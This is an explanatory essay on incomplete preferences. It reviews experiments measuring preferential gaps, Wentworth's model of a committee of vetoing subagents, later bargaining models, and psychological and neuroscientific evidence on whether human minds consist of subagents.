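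Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, studied choices between headsets instead of lotteries. In two experiments, they analysed 282 people's choices from 26 menus of two to five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths; one, for example, was wireless but came from a less familiar brand. In the forced group, 128 people had to pick a headset from every menu. The other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end of the session, for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. In this second group, 35% postponed at least one choice.

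Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose, for example by picking a wireless headset over a famous brand from one menu and doing the opposite from another. In the group that could postpone, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of the group that had to choose. However, people who postpone make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus. About 10% of the simulated people who could postpone were consistent by luck, and almost none of those who had to choose were. Subtracting these percentages leaves 61% and 57%, so most of the difference disappears.

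A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Among people who were forced to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Among those who could postpone, the two groups were about equally consistent (72% of the decisive and 78% of the indecisive). We would expect this if indecisive people have more gaps in their preferences and contradict themselves when they have to choose anyway.

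Someone with gaps in their preferences might choose only when they prefer one option to everything else on the menu, and otherwise wait. Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one there. For 81% of the people who postponed, this rule fits better than maximizing a single utility function. This is a weak test, because someone who maximizes a single utility function never pays to postpone. The rule also predicts every choice and every delay for 30% of those who postponed, which is more impressive.

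People probably didn't postpone mainly to avoid the effort of thinking, since they didn't postpone more often on larger menus. The fee alone was too weak a deterrent to rule this out. A person paid it only if they won a headset, which one in four did, and the computer drew a menu on which they had postponed. For any single menu, the chance of paying was below 1%, whereas the effort of choosing was certain. If people had been gradually discovering what they liked, they would have postponed less as the session went on, but they didn't.

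Participants also didn't postpone more in the first experiment, where they could try on the headsets before the final choice, than in the second, where they couldn't. That counts against the idea that they postponed to get information, although the higher fee in the first experiment may have hidden such an effect.

The first experiment also included menus with only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who postponed on these menus, where there was nothing to compare, and kept 86 in the optional group. Their main results hold with the 58 included. But those 58 people postponed for some reason other than lacking a preference between two headsets, and that reason may also have influenced the people who stayed in the analysis.

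### Choosing to randomize

Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between two urns of red and black balls. A person won €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour. The first urn's mix was known and changed over 21 decisions, from 100 red balls to 100 black ones. The second urn's mix was unknown and stayed the same. In each decision people could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair chance device.

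The known urn was slightly better or worse in each decision than in the one before, so the list works as a series of small improvements. A person who is indifferent at one decision should have a preference at the next, but about half of the people left the choice to chance more than once.

To check for mistakes, Cettolin and Riedl ran a version that replaced the two urns with a known lottery and a sure payment, and hardly anyone left more than one decision to chance. If people had been careless or had enjoyed randomizing, they should have done it here too. Something about the unknown urn led people to randomize, which fits Bewley's model, in which gaps in preferences come from beliefs.

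But people with complete preferences may have a reason to randomize when they don't know the odds. *Randomize at your own Risk* recalls the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's argument that a randomizing device can turn uncertainty into known risk. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have an even chance of winning, whatever mix of colours the urn holds. Tossing a coin to choose between a known urn and an unknown one gives less protection, but it still makes your chance of winning depend less on the unknown urn.

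In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate these explanations. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, it tested whether people would pay a small amount to randomize. Someone who likes randomizing should be willing to pay, while someone with a gap in their preferences has no need to, because they can pick an urn themselves. Of the people who randomized repeatedly, about half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. If half of people randomize repeatedly and half of those do so because of gaps, then about a quarter of people have gaps by this measure.

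Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, found much more randomizing in choices with known odds. They analysed the answers of 148 students. One question offered an even chance of $20 or nothing against a sure sum that rose from row to row. In each row, the student picked a number from 0 to 10 that set the chance of getting each option. Someone who maximizes expected utility should randomize in one row at most, because mixing two options is never better than taking the better one. Yet 72% of the students randomized in several rows, on average when the sure sum was between $5.30 and $11.90. Only 21% never did so in any of the three questions of this kind.

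Random mistakes are unlikely to explain ranges this wide. People make most of their mistakes when options are nearly equal in value, and Agranov and Ortoleva note that the students' numbers changed in an orderly way down the list. The location of the ranges also fits the idea of several utility functions. Of the students who randomized on this question, 73% gave the lottery some chance even when the sure sum was above $10, the lottery's average payoff, as if they had not settled how cautious to be.

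A taste for randomizing is harder to rule out. Someone with complete preferences can like a random mixture of two lotteries better than either one, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't separate this from incompleteness. A set of utility functions doesn't predict randomizing. If a person has a gap between two lotteries, they also have one between each lottery and any mixture of the two, so they may randomize but have no reason to prefer it. To treat randomizing as a sign of gaps, we have to assume that people use chance to escape a decision they can't make.

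*Difficult Decisions* gives this assumption some support. It describes a payment scheme under which a wide range of models with complete preferences can explain only certain answers. When people's answers didn't fit standard expected utility, these models usually couldn't explain them either, and people who gave such answers also tended to randomize deliberately.

Even so, experiments with known odds have produced different results. Cettolin and Riedl found almost no repeated randomizing between a lottery and a sure payment, while Agranov and Ortoleva found it in most of their students. The response format may explain the difference. People with a gap in their preferences may be reluctant to tick a box that describes them as indifferent, while a scale from 0 to 10 may encourage people to use the middle numbers.

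### Saying "I don't know"

Experimenters can also ask people directly whether they have a preference, but it is hard to give them a reason to answer carefully, since nobody can pay someone according to a preference they say they lack. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) told people that an algorithm would learn from their answers which gambles they liked, then choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they answered with "I don't know". This gave people a reason to report their preferences accurately, including when they had none.

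In the main experiment, 639 people each made 50 comparisons between gambles that paid up to about $20, depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say that they didn't know. Of these people, 39% said at least once that they didn't know. They said it 3.3 times on average, so it was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons.

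People seem to have understood the difference between a gap in their preferences and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% reported a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones. "I don't know" was the slowest answer, taking 10.5 seconds on average against 8.8 for a strict preference, although the difference could be due to chance. If people had used it to avoid thinking, it should have been the fastest.

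Most of these gaps didn't come from uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact probabilities, 37% still reported at least one. But the gaps in Cettolin and Riedl's urn experiment seemed to depend on unknown odds.

In a version with more complicated gambles, 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to suggest that 39% is a lower bound. But that version hid some of the payoffs and wrote others as long sums, so many of these people may have lacked information or patience for arithmetic. The 39% could still be too low, because people who can't otherwise compare two gambles may use a rule of thumb, such as always taking the one with the better worst outcome, and then report a preference.

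### Changed answers

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people make the same comparisons without the options to report a tie or a gap. People now chose the other gamble in 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, and 95% of them did this at least once. If each reversal reveals an unreported gap, 98% of people have incomplete preferences.

This figure is weak evidence, because a small amount of noise could also produce it. Each person stated about 45 strict preferences. If everyone had complete preferences but gave a random wrong answer one time in fifteen, about 95% of people would still reverse themselves at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common on the comparisons where other people most often said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. This fits hidden gaps in people's preferences, but it also fits noise if reversals and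 "don't know" answers both happen mostly when two gambles are close in value. They acknowledge that they can't tell gaps from random variation in choice.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that when people change their answers to a repeated question, researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Researchers also debate what it means when people's answers change with the form of the question. Cailloux and Destercke cite experiments in which people gave more weight to the most prominent feature when choosing between two options than when adjusting one option to match the other. They take this as a sign that people lack a clear preference between some options.

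*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) tests how much of one such difference noise can explain. In about 70–80% of the experiments it covers, people chose the safer option more often than their stated values for the options implied. Noisy answers from people with stable preferences could largely explain this when the analysis takes into account only the average preference in the population, but often not when it also includes each person's stated value. Noise therefore explains some of the difference but probably not all of it, and the rest could come from gaps in people's preferences or from preferences that shift with the question.

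People may also change their answers because they are still working out what they want. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although nobody received new information about the headsets. Some people may have discovered a ranking they already had and others may have formed one while choosing, but their choices would look the same in both cases.

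*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same experimental data. The intransitivity, if real, would be a problem for sets of utility functions, which can represent only transitive preferences.

### How far the methods agree

The methods give very different estimates of how common gaps are:

| Sign of a gap | People who show it | How often |
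|---|---|---|
| Postponing a choice of headset (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | 35% | About one menu in six, across everyone |
| Randomizing repeatedly with an unknown urn (Cettolin and Riedl) | About half | Two or more of 21 decisions |
| Randomizing over a range (Agranov and Ortoleva) | 79% | About half the rows, among those who randomize |
| Saying "I don't know" (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 39% | About 3% of comparisons, across everyone |

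Experiments that let people postpone a choice and experiments that let them say "I don't know" classify similar shares of people as having incomplete preferences. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 35% figure for postponing includes people who put off almost every choice. The experiments also differ so much in how often people showed a gap in their preferences that they may not be measuring the same thing. Experiments that let people randomize give higher figures, probably because some people like to randomize.

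A substantial minority of people, perhaps a third, probably have some preferential gaps even in simple choices with small stakes, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that nearly everyone does. In comparisons between simple gambles, gaps that people recognize and report are rare. They may be more common between goods with different strengths, although the figure of one menu in six also includes delays unrelated to gaps.

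None of these experiments involved a choice like the one between law and music. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reported gaps mostly between dissimilar gambles, which suggests that gaps are more common in choices between very different things. But the cases that best motivate the theory are the hardest to test, because nobody can have people choose a career 50 times.

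## How does a committee of vetoing subagents represent incomplete preferences?

A set of utility functions doesn't determine what someone with a preferential gap between two pizzas will do when a waiter offers to swap one for the other. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, proposed that the person keeps the pizza they already have. We can then describe the person as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every change. Wentworth used this argument to support the idea that human minds contain many subagents with competing wants.

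### From a graph to a committee

Wentworth starts from the standard argument that an agent must either maximize a utility function or waste resources. He draws the agent's preferences as a graph where each option is a point and arrows lead from worse options to better ones. The agent prefers B to A exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to B. Wentworth rules out loops, because they would expose the agent to a money pump, but he does not require a path between every pair of options.

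If a graph has no loops, we can line up the options so that every arrow points forward, and an option's place in the line then works much like an Aumann utility. Wentworth objects that this treats a missing preference as a hidden one, whereas some systems have no hidden preference and stay where they are.

A committee reproduces this behaviour if it follows the *veto rule*: accept a change only if no member loses by it and at least one gains, and otherwise keep what you have. (Wentworth's own version also allows changes that make no difference to any member.) Let the two concerns from the pizza example be the members:

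| Offered swap | First member's score | Second member's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom → pepperoni | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Swap |
| Pepperoni → mushroom | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | Keep pepperoni |
| Mushroom → anchovy | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | Keep mushroom |
| Anchovy → mushroom | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | Keep anchovy |

The committee also vetoes swaps between pepperoni and anchovy in both directions. A single utility function compares every pair of options, so representing these incomplete preferences over the three pizzas takes exactly two members.

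### How many members an ordering needs

An ordering's *order dimension* is the smallest number of committee members that can reproduce it. We can picture each member as one axis of a space, and an option's utilities as its coordinates.

Some preference orderings can only be represented by a committee with more than two members. Suppose someone likes mushrooms, peppers and olives, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. The menu has six pizzas, one for each single topping and one for each pair. The person prefers mushroom-and-pepper to plain mushroom, but has a preferential gap between plain mushroom and pepper-and-olive.

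Because of that gap, at least one member must score mushroom above pepper-and-olive. Otherwise the whole committee would agree that pepper-and-olive is at least as good. Likewise, some member must score pepper above mushroom-and-olive, and some member must score olive above mushroom-and-pepper.

No member can do two of these jobs. A member that did the first two would score mushroom above pepper-and-olive, and pepper above mushroom-and-olive. But it can't score pepper-and-olive below pepper, or mushroom-and-olive below mushroom. It would therefore have to score mushroom above pepper and pepper above mushroom, which is impossible. So the committee needs at least three members, and three are enough if each cares about a single topping.

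The same reasoning shows that ten toppings would need ten members. That is few compared with the 1,024 pizzas one can make from ten toppings, because the preferences have a simple structure. In general, an ordering of four or more options can need up to half as many members as there are options. Finding the smallest committee can also be hard. A computer can quickly check whether two members are enough for a finite ordering, but no known method for checking whether three are enough is fast on every large ordering.

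With infinitely many options, the size of the committee can stop reflecting conflict. Mathematicians traditionally count the complete rankings needed to produce an ordering, while *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) counts real-valued functions. The two counts agree for finite sets of options but can differ for infinite ones. For example, one ranking completely describes a driver who always prefers the safer route and uses speed only to break ties. But if safety and speed both vary continuously, no single utility function represents that ranking. No finite set of utility functions does either, because their sum would be a single function that did. The driver would therefore need an infinite committee despite having no gaps in their preferences.

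### Preferences that depend on the past

Wentworth argues that we need the rule of keeping what one has to describe *path-dependent* preferences, which vary with how the agent got to where it is. He imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we ignore where he came from, these preferences form a loop.

Wentworth's solution is to include the history in the description of each option. "New York" becomes two states, New York via DC and New York via Philadelphia, and so does "Boston". One arrow now leads from Boston via DC to New York via DC, and another leads from New York via Philadelphia to Boston via Philadelphia, so the loop disappears. Wentworth calls the added information *hidden state* because an observer who sees only the city can't see it. No move leads from New York via DC to New York via Philadelphia,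 so the traveller has no preference between them.

By the same theorem as before, a committee can represent these preferences, but its members are peculiar because they care about the route, and nothing in the story suggests that any part of the traveller does. The traveller has a gap between Boston via DC and Boston via Philadelphia, so some member must score Boston via DC higher. That member can't score New York via DC any lower than Boston via DC, or New York via Philadelphia any higher than Boston via Philadelphia. It therefore scores both cities higher via DC than via Philadelphia. Another member must score both higher via Philadelphia.

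The traveller doesn't need a committee, because a single utility function predicts every choice they can make. It assigns 1 to New York via DC and Boston via Philadelphia, and 0 to the other two states. Once history is part of the options, the traveller can never choose between states with different histories, so the missing preferences between those states don't affect behaviour.

### A market as a committee

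Wentworth's main example of hidden state is a financial market. Traders accept a deal only if it doesn't make them worse off, so each has a veto over deals that involve their goods. The deals that the market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and an outsider who sees only prices doesn't know this distribution.

Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, illustrates this with two traders who own peppers and mushrooms. The figures below are new, because his swap the two traders' equilibrium holdings and use a different total stock in each of his two cases. Suppose a market holds 300 peppers and 300 mushrooms, which trade one for one. An outsider offers 450 peppers for 175 mushrooms.

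- In one version of the market, Carol owns everything. She scores her holdings by multiplying peppers by mushrooms. The deal would raise her score from 300 × 300 = 90,000 to 750 × 125 = 93,750, so she accepts.
- In the other version, Alice has 200 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and Bob has 100 peppers and 200 mushrooms. Alice multiplies peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob multiplies peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. With only 125 mushrooms left, they would need at least 800 peppers between them for both to be as well off as before. The deal would leave them with 750, so they refuse.

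The market's total holdings, the price and the offer are the same in both versions, so no utility function of those totals can explain both answers.

Wentworth connects this to what economists call the non-existence of a representative agent, a single imaginary consumer who stands in for a whole population. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, cite William Gorman's 1953 result that total demand depends on total income alone only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra dollar in the same way. They prove a related result: the utility of the average holding, for some representative person, equals the weighted average of everyone's utilities only if utility is linear in the goods. Their theorem covers only representatives whose utility functions come from the same family as everyone else's, so it doesn't rule out a market having some other kind of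 utility function.

Soares says that nobody should expect a market to have preferences over total stocks. The natural options are assignments of goods to people, and it isn't odd for a market to treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" differently from "Bob gains 25,000 peppers".

In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that gaps remain even then. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two together would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob no worse off. These gaps affect behaviour, unlike the traveller's. Soares answers that sensible traders would accept both trades and share the peppers, and Wentworth later retracted the committee argument on similar grounds.

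### What about uncertainty?

*Why Subagents?* covers only choices without risk. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, an agent that doesn't waste resources would act like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, and he called this "a wide-open problem".

Dubra and colleagues had solved part of this problem fifteen years earlier. They proved that a committee of expected-utility maximizers can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the theorem's axioms.

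The theorem falls short of Wentworth's conjecture in several ways. It takes Independence as a premise, whereas he hoped to derive the committee from the fact that the agent doesn't waste resources. It also takes the probabilities as given, so the committee's members can't disagree about what is likely, though Galaabaatar and Karni's later work allows this. The theorem describes a single ranking of lotteries at one moment. It doesn't specify what the agent currently holds, how the members respond to news, or whether they will keep to earlier decisions. The veto rule depends on what the agent currently holds, and path dependence depends on all three.

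### Does the committee exist?

Any preferences without loops can be represented as a committee, whatever produced them, so being able to represent someone's preferences this way is no evidence that the person contains subagents. Wentworth describes his result as a theoretical foundation for the view that people contain many negotiating subagents, but the mathematics can't support that view by itself.

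A person's incomplete preferences often don't determine which committee to look for. Suppose someone has no preference between any two of three pizzas. A committee of two members who rank the pizzas in opposite orders will veto every swap. There are three such committees, and they all predict the same behaviour, as does the assumption that the person has never thought about pizza.

In a 2023 online discussion of a later essay that built on Wentworth's model, one reader objected that a person may have gaps in their preferences because they lack information or the time to compare the options, with no subagents involved. Another replied that the committee model describes behaviour without making any claim about mechanism, and that it fits a person with too little time just as well. The first reader agreed, but warned that even if the description fits someone, we can't assume they will do everything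 a committee would do.

In the essay's example, an agent has A and has a gap between A and B. Someone offers to swap its A for B plus a dollar, and later to swap B for A plus a dollar. If two subagents with opposite rankings each have a veto, and neither would give up its favourite for a dollar, the agent refuses the first offer and gains nothing. But an agent with the same gap that doesn't follow the veto rule could accept both offers and end up with A and two dollars, without ever choosing something it liked less than what it had.

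The veto rule adds something to the preferences, because a gap permits the agent to keep what it has, swap or toss a coin, while the rule requires it to keep what it has. The rule also doesn't settle the choice when the agent has nothing to keep. If a waiter offers mushroom or anchovy pizza to someone who has neither, each member will veto the other's choice, though the person will presumably still pick one. Wentworth has accepted in discussion that preferences leave this choice open and that the system's internal structure has to settle it. Keeping what one has also doesn't prove that there is a gap, since someone who slightly prefers anchovy but dislikes the bother of swapping will keep whichever pizza they have.

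Wentworth also gives an evolutionary argument for real subagents. If we alter one member of a committee at random, the result is still a committee, and its preferences still have no loops. A random change to another kind of decision-making system is likely to create a loop and waste resources. He conjectures that evolution can therefore improve committees more easily than it can improve systems that merely behave like them. This does concern mechanism, but a random change to a single utility function never creates a loop either, so the argument gives no reason to expect a committee rather than one maximizer. We would need further evidence to expect a committee, such as signs that different parts of the brain pursue different goals.

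### Bargaining instead of vetoes

Later models keep the subagents but replace the veto. In Scott Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, the subagents bargain. Garrabrant's *Respecting your local preferences* describes an agent that is two thirds a part that wants to save the world and one third a part that wants to play video games. The larger part first proposes spending all the time on saving the world because it has the majority, but this fails, and the parts turn to *Nash bargaining*. They choose the option with the highest product of their utilities, each raised to a power that reflects the part's weight. If each part's utility is the share of time it gets, the agent spends two thirds of its time on saving the world and one third on games.

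The split can also depend on circumstances. Suppose there are five equally likely worlds, in which an hour of work is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units respectively. The best bargain is to play games all day in the first two and work all day in the other three. The part that likes games gets slightly more than a third of the time, in the worlds where work would achieve least.

This changes which of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions the agent violates. A vetoing committee of expected-utility maximizers satisfies Independence but not completeness. Garrabrant's agent compares any two options by a single number, so its preferences are complete, but they violate Independence. He gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may move to Atlanta, which Alice prefers, or Boston, which Bob prefers more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be wonderful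 for him and no better than Boston for her. Suppose California scores 1 for Alice and 10 for Bob, and that the two have equal weight (the scores are invented for illustration):

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The couple would choose Boston over Atlanta, but they choose Atlanta as a fallback to California. Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable because Bob already does well in the plan, so it is fair for Alice to get the fallback. If the job falls through, they have to stick to Atlanta, even though they would pick Boston if they started afresh. One critic replied that they could do better with a kind of insurance, where they move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant answered that he is describing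 cases where nothing Bob could give Alice would make up for moving to Boston.

Multiplying the scores, unlike adding them, gives the same ranking whatever units we use. If we express Bob's utility in units a tenth of the size, every product grows tenfold. But the ranking can depend on where each scale starts. If we add 10 to each of Bob's scores, Atlanta beats Boston by 33 to 14. A bargaining model therefore needs a zero point and a weight for each subagent, and preferences that only record what the whole committee agrees on provide neither.

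*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar rule to trained neural networks. It treats a network's output as a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that several hypothetical subagents would assign. For example, if one subagent gives two outcomes chances of 90% and 10%, another gives each 50%, and both have equal weight, the network gives them 75% and 25%. The subagents keep a limited veto, because if any subagent with nonzero weight gives an outcome zero probability, the network does too. But the objection about mechanism applies here as well, since many different pairs of subagents would produce 75% and 25%, including two that both hold those odds.

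Richard Ngo calls his model *coalitional agency*. He starts with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight, and with equal weights it doesn't care how the cake is divided. Neither can rely on it to look after their interests, and both have a reason to lie about how much they want cake.

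Ngo suggests that the subagents would instead agree on a procedure that gives each of them a reason to take part honestly, such as "I cut, you choose". For a mind with many subagents, he proposes a prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to decide which subagent's plan goes ahead, and votes to set the plans' goals. Each subagent has a share of influence over these procedures but can't block a decision that goes against it.

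One objection to the cake example is that maximizing a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can benefit them both. If cake is sometimes cheaper to deliver to Alice and sometimes to Bob, always delivering it where it is cheaper may give each of them more on average than an even split would. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers, but doubts that real ones could trust each other to keep the deal once one of them held all the cake. He describes his model as vague and tentative, and has not proved that bargaining subagents would choose the procedures he proposes or that the resulting coalition would have stable preferences.

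## Is the human mind made of subagents?

A committee can describe a person's choices perfectly even if the person's brain contains nothing like one. For the model to be true of brains, they would need to have:

- *Parts with lasting goals.* Each part has to pursue something of its own from one situation to the next, and try another way when the old one stops working.
- *Conflict.* At least two parts have to favour different actions.
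- *A power to block.* A part that would lose by a change has to be able to stop it, however much the others would gain.

Inner conflict is the easiest sign of subagents to find, but it proves little. Someone putting in eye drops struggles against their own blink, but the blink has no goal that it could pursue in another way. Plato argued that a thirsty person who refuses to drink must have one part that wants the water and another that holds back. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* says that without a theory of what a self is, it is hard to tell whether inner conflict shows that we are more than one agent. If selves emerge from mental processes, one mechanism could produce several of them.

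In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines a more direct test, in which an AI would calculate which goals someone's brain pursues from a scan of all its connections. He bets that the AI would find several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than a single one, though he expects neither picture to be complete. Nobody can run this test yet, so the available evidence is indirect.

### How conflicts get settled

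The AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of many simple "agencies". Kaj Sotala quotes one of his examples in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. Minsky was growing sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him working, even though Challenger wasn't interested in that kind of problem. Minsky thought his agency for work had used anger to hold off sleep, and had needed the fantasy because it couldn't control anger or sleep directly. He reasoned that an animal able to switch off sleep or hunger would soon die, so evolution must have removed the direct connections.

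If Minsky is right, no part of the mind has a veto. The agency for work can't block sleep itself, so it has to activate another part that opposes sleep. But his evidence is an anecdote about his own mind and a guess about evolution.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie places the conflict between the same person at different times. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. Ainslie explains such reversals with a smooth curve, but a simpler formula shows the idea. Suppose someone values any money they can't have today at 80% of its amount. Tomorrow's $11 is then worth $8.80 to them, so they take the $10. When both sums are a year away, they are worth $8.80 and $8, so the person plans to wait for the $11. Once the year is up, they change their mind. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* tells a similar story about Maud,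 who sets her alarm for six at bedtime and keeps hitting the snooze button in the morning. ("Akrasia" is the philosophical term for weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgment.)

Ainslie thinks that successive selves can strike a bargain by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose a person values all later money at 80% of its amount and will choose between $10 immediately and $11 a day later three times, a week apart, starting today. If they expect to do every time what they do today, taking the early money is worth 10 + 8 + 8 = $26 to them, and waiting is worth 3 × 8.80 = $26.40. They therefore prefer to wait, although they would take the $10 if they were considering today's choice alone. The bargain holds only while the person believes that one lapse will lead to others.

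Each successive self decides alone when its turn comes, so the selves don't form a committee. An earlier self can only try to influence a later one, for instance by putting the alarm clock across the room. The selves also don't have to be separate parts of a brain, since a single formula with a single discount produces both Maud's plan and her change of mind.

In Sotala's series on multiagent models of mind, the parts are active at the same time. He adopts a neuroscientific model in which different brain systems send "bids" for and against actions to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. A strong bid inhibits the competing systems until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. For example, someone who is bored may want to let their mind wander but reach for their phone anyway, because checking it has often been rewarding and so the habit's bid is strong.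 Imagining the benefits of a new habit can bring in bids from other systems that respond to those benefits.

A bid's weight depends on how important the system's concern is in that situation. Sotala notes that this amounts to an implicit calculation of expected utility. If so, the model doesn't explain preferential gaps very well, because as long as the weights stay fixed, the totals rank every pair of actions, as the weighted sum of the two pizza concerns did. The person's preferences may change when hunger or fear changes the weights, but at any one moment they are complete.

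### Protectors and the evidence from therapy

Sotala also draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a family of parts. "Exiles" hold painful memories, and "protectors" try to keep those memories out of mind and prevent anything similar from happening again. A protector can overrule the part that does ordinary planning.

Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. This leaves him no time for himself, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. In therapy, Eric would revisit the original memories. If he came to see that refusing a request no longer leads to punishment, the protectors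 could relax.

Internal Family Systems is the closest of these accounts to the committee model, because a protector can stop an action and has a goal that can last for decades. But Eric's protectors don't need the consent of his other parts to act. One of them makes him say yes even when this leaves his other needs unmet. In the committee model, a member representing those needs would have vetoed this.

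In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala says the theory put him off for a long time because it sounded fake and his own mind didn't seem to be split into parts. He and several people he knows have since found it a very effective way of thinking about people. Clinical trials of Internal Family Systems therapy are few and small. In a 2013 trial, patients with rheumatoid arthritis who had nine months of the therapy reported less pain than patients who received only education about their illness.

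Such results can show that a therapy helps, but not why. The patients may have benefited from the attention, from facing painful memories or from being kinder to themselves. An otherwise identical therapy that never mentioned parts would be a better comparison. Even if patients did worse in that therapy, it might only be because a fear is easier to face when imagined as a frightened child, as Eric imagines his fear of refusing people.

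Patients' reports are also weak evidence, since a therapist who asks people to look for parts will probably hear about some. One reader of Sotala's introduction looked inward and found agents arguing about whether they represented real structures in the brain or were a puppet show. The reader wished for a brain scan to settle the question.

Sotala also allows for a weaker reading, in which parts are passive sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. Eric would then have one decision-making system that sometimes relies on the belief that refusing is dangerous and sometimes on the belief that he needs more rest. A critic of the series went further and argued that there is no need to assume agency, because conflicting motor programs can explain why people act against their own plans. The critic added that people who believe in inner agents tend to treat parts of themselves as enemies.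 Eric's story is consistent with both of these simpler explanations.

### Habits without goals

There is better evidence that people and animals have more than one system for controlling action. A review that Sotala quotes distinguishes *goal-directed* control, which chooses actions by the value of their expected results, from *habitual* control, in which a situation directly triggers a response. An experienced driver can steer and change gear by habit while holding a conversation, but switches to goal-directed control when someone steps into the road, and the switch takes time. Habits are more dominant after long practice and under stress.

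These two systems can conflict, as when a driver abroad swerves the wrong way in an emergency. But a habit doesn't seem to have a goal. Rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of what their actions get them. If a rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, the food isn't its goal. The habit is more like a complex reflex than a subagent with a utility function.

The review also describes a model of how the brain might decide which system is in control. In this model, the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are. The more accurate system directs behaviour, and the other system has no way to block the result.

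### Two systems or one value signal?

Stronger evidence for subagents would be different parts of the brain valuing the same reward differently. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) summarizes and extends the best-known finding of this kind, which McClure and three co-authors reported in 2004. The 2004 experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Fourteen people chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that would come at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the delays from none to six weeks, and each participant received their pick from one randomly drawn choice.

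Several areas were more active when one of the options was money on the same day, including the ventral striatum (which responds to rewards), the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and more so in difficult choices. The researchers concluded that one system is drawn to immediate rewards while another weighs rewards at any delay.

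They also predicted that people's choices would depend on the relative activity of the two systems. When people passed up same-day money for the larger sum, the lateral areas were more active than the reward areas, as predicted. When people took the same-day money, activity in the two sets of areas was about equal, with only a trend toward more activity in the reward areas. McClure and colleagues later extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

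In 2007, Kable and Glimcher reached a different conclusion in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*. They scanned ten people choosing between a fixed sum now and a later sum that varied in size and delay, and estimated how steeply each person discounted delayed money. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with how much the delayed money was worth to that person. Suppose $40 in a month is worth $35 today to a patient person and $15 to an impatient one. A system that responds mainly to immediate rewards should respond weakly to the delayed $40 in both people. Kable and Glimcher's results look more like a single signal that matches each person's patience.

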